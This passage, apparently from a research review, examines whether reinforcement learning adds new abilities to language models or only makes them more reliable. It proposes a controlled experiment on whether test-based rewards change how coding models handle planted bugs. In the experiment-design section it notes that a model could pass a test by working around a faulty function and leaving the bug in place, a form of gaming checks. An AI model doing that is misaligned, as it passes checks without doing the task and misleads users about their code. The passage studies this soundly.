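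Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, showed that many reported reversals, in which a trained model beats its starting model with few attempts but falls behind with many, were too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of nine public models met the statistical standard for a reversal, by a narrow margin, and none did after correction for multiple tests. On 542 short coding problems, two trained models beat their starting model with one attempt and showed no statistically supported reversal when answers could run to 8,000 tokens. With a 2,000-token limit, both fell behind at every number of attempts because more of their answers were cut off.

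Even with a generous token limit, two small models still fell behind the starting model on mathematics when allowed many attempts per problem, because they had become almost unable to solve a few problems that the starting model sometimes solved. Training affected problems unevenly. For example, the starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 attempts but never solved the second, because it had settled on the same wrong answer.

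The strongest evidence that training can add ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a small language for writing programs that sort robots by the colored patterns on their tapes, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 attempts, so rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed to nearly 100%.

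*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 on mathematics, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 0.5 points across five models. Adding a few of a teacher's worked examples near the limit of each model's ability, followed by reinforcement learning, raised it by 9.8 points. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that an unchanged or falling average can hide gains, because some problems become solvable while a larger number are no longer solved.

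Ability and reliability are also less distinct than they appear in the dispute. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making single steps more reliable can bring long problems within reach. If a solution needs 50 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed in more than a third of them.

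Reinforcement learning thus seems mainly to make existing abilities more reliable, but it can add new ones when the rewards or examples help the model learn them. These studies don't show whether training changes how a model treats flawed code, because their models were always trying to solve the problem they had been given. A model that repairs an unmentioned bug in 1% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards has changed its disposition, even if it gained no new ability. Sampling a starting model hundreds of times on flawed code, with an unrelated request, would show whether it sometimes made unprompted repairs before training.

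Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, come closest to describing training as a change of disposition. They compared the strategies that a base model and its trained version used on 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops on coding problems. Still, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 sampled answers from the base model. Training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code had opposite effects on the model's success at a set of contest programming problems when it was allowed many attempts.

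Their mathematical model can be applied to checking given code by treating "check the code first" and "build on it directly" as two strategies. If only checking leads to passing programs, training should favor checking. If both pass equally often, the model predicts that a small penalty for drifting from the starting model will preserve the original balance between them. Without the penalty, the strategy that was more common at the start takes over. So if a base model rarely checks, training it without the penalty on tests that miss the bug would make checking even rarer.

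### Other differences between old and new models

A current coding agent differs from Codex in many ways besides test rewards, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of those rewards. The table lists some of the other differences that could make the agent continue fewer bugs, and ways to control for them.

| Difference | How it could reduce continued bugs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Newer pretraining data | The model has seen more discussion of common mistakes | Start every version from the same base model |
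| Debugging examples in instruction tuning | The model learns repair before any reinforcement learning | Use identical tuning examples, without repairs |
| Memorized fixes | The model recalls the correct version of a public function | Write new functions and plant new bugs |
| Tools | An agent runs the code and sees it fail | Give every version the same tools, or none |
| System prompts | A product's built-in instructions ask for careful review | Run the models directly, with the same instructions |
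| Token limits | The model has more room to check the code | Use the same generous limit and report cut-off answers |

These differences don't all favor the newer model. A system prompt that tells an agent to keep to its task, for example, could stop it from repairing a bug. Matching two finished products on a few of these points is not enough, because developers rarely disclose the rest.

### The missing experiment

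A proper test would start from one base model and change only the reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues note that code projects usually begin with an instruction-tuned model, because training directly from a base model can be unstable and less effective. The researchers could therefore give every copy the same light instruction tuning, with no examples of repair, and then divide the copies into four groups:

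| Training group | Code in the training prompts | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | None | Nothing |
| Sound code | No planted bug | The requested feature |
| Bug covered | Planted bug | The feature, including results that the bug makes wrong |
| Bug not covered | The same planted bug | The feature, but only results that the bug doesn't affect |

None of the prompts would mention a bug. One might contain the finished but faulty `sum_to` and ask for a function `average_to(n)` that uses it and returns 0 when n is 0. The test `average_to(4) == 2.5` covers the bug, because the faulty loop would make `average_to(4)` return 1.5. The test `average_to(0) == 0` doesn't cover the bug, but it catches a program that divides by zero. A model could also pass the covering test by calculating the average without `sum_to`, leaving the bug in place. The researchers would therefore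 need to record what each model did during training as well as its reward.

The three trained groups should have the same number of tasks and training steps, and several runs each. They should also have a similar share of prompts on which some attempts pass and others fail, since GRPO learns little from prompts on which all attempts pass or all fail. Otherwise, the group with bugs that its tests don't cover might change less only because those tests were easier to pass.

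Weak tests could also make that group less able in general. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, mixing in problems whose tests accepted wrong programs made accuracy on new problems drop suddenly partway through training. This is one more reason to compare continuation rates and not just success rates.

After training, the researchers would give every model new code with planted bugs and a request unrelated to the bugs, such as adding a function or writing documentation. The model could edit the whole file and comment in its reply. Some bugs should resemble those in training, some should be of new kinds, and some should be security flaws. Each buggy program would also need a correct version, to check for needless edits and false warnings. The researchers would count how often each model continued the bug, worked around it, repaired it, rewrote the code or warned the user. In separate conversations, they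 would test whether the model could complete the task with the correct code and identify the bug when asked.

The results could then point to different explanations:

| Result, for bugs the models can identify | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer continued after training on covered bugs, but only for similar bugs | The model learned what the tests rewarded |
| Fewer continued after training on covered bugs, including new kinds and security flaws | It learned a general habit of checking |
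| Fewer continued in all three trained groups | Something other than test coverage mattered, such as longer reasoning |
| No change in the continuation rate, but more bugs identified | Its ability grew and its disposition didn't |
| Fewer continued, but more edits to the sound twins | It became readier to edit any code |

Detecting a fall in the continuation rate from 40% to 30% would take roughly 360 qualifying tasks per group if each group had its own tasks, and usually fewer if all groups shared them. Adding tasks would help more than adding attempts per task. In one of Yang's calculations for pass@k, the chance of detecting a real difference was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts at each, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts at each.

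The training is feasible even for large models. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports that reinforcement learning alone, on 1,700 tasks, improved Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. The project started with a finished coding model and planted no bugs, so it provides a model to compare before and after training, but not the test groups or the measurements of unprompted repair.

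An easier start would be to run only the final evaluation on public code models, such as CodeR1 and DeepCoder, and on their starting models, which are also public. This would show whether the continuation rate changed at all, but not whether test coverage mattered.
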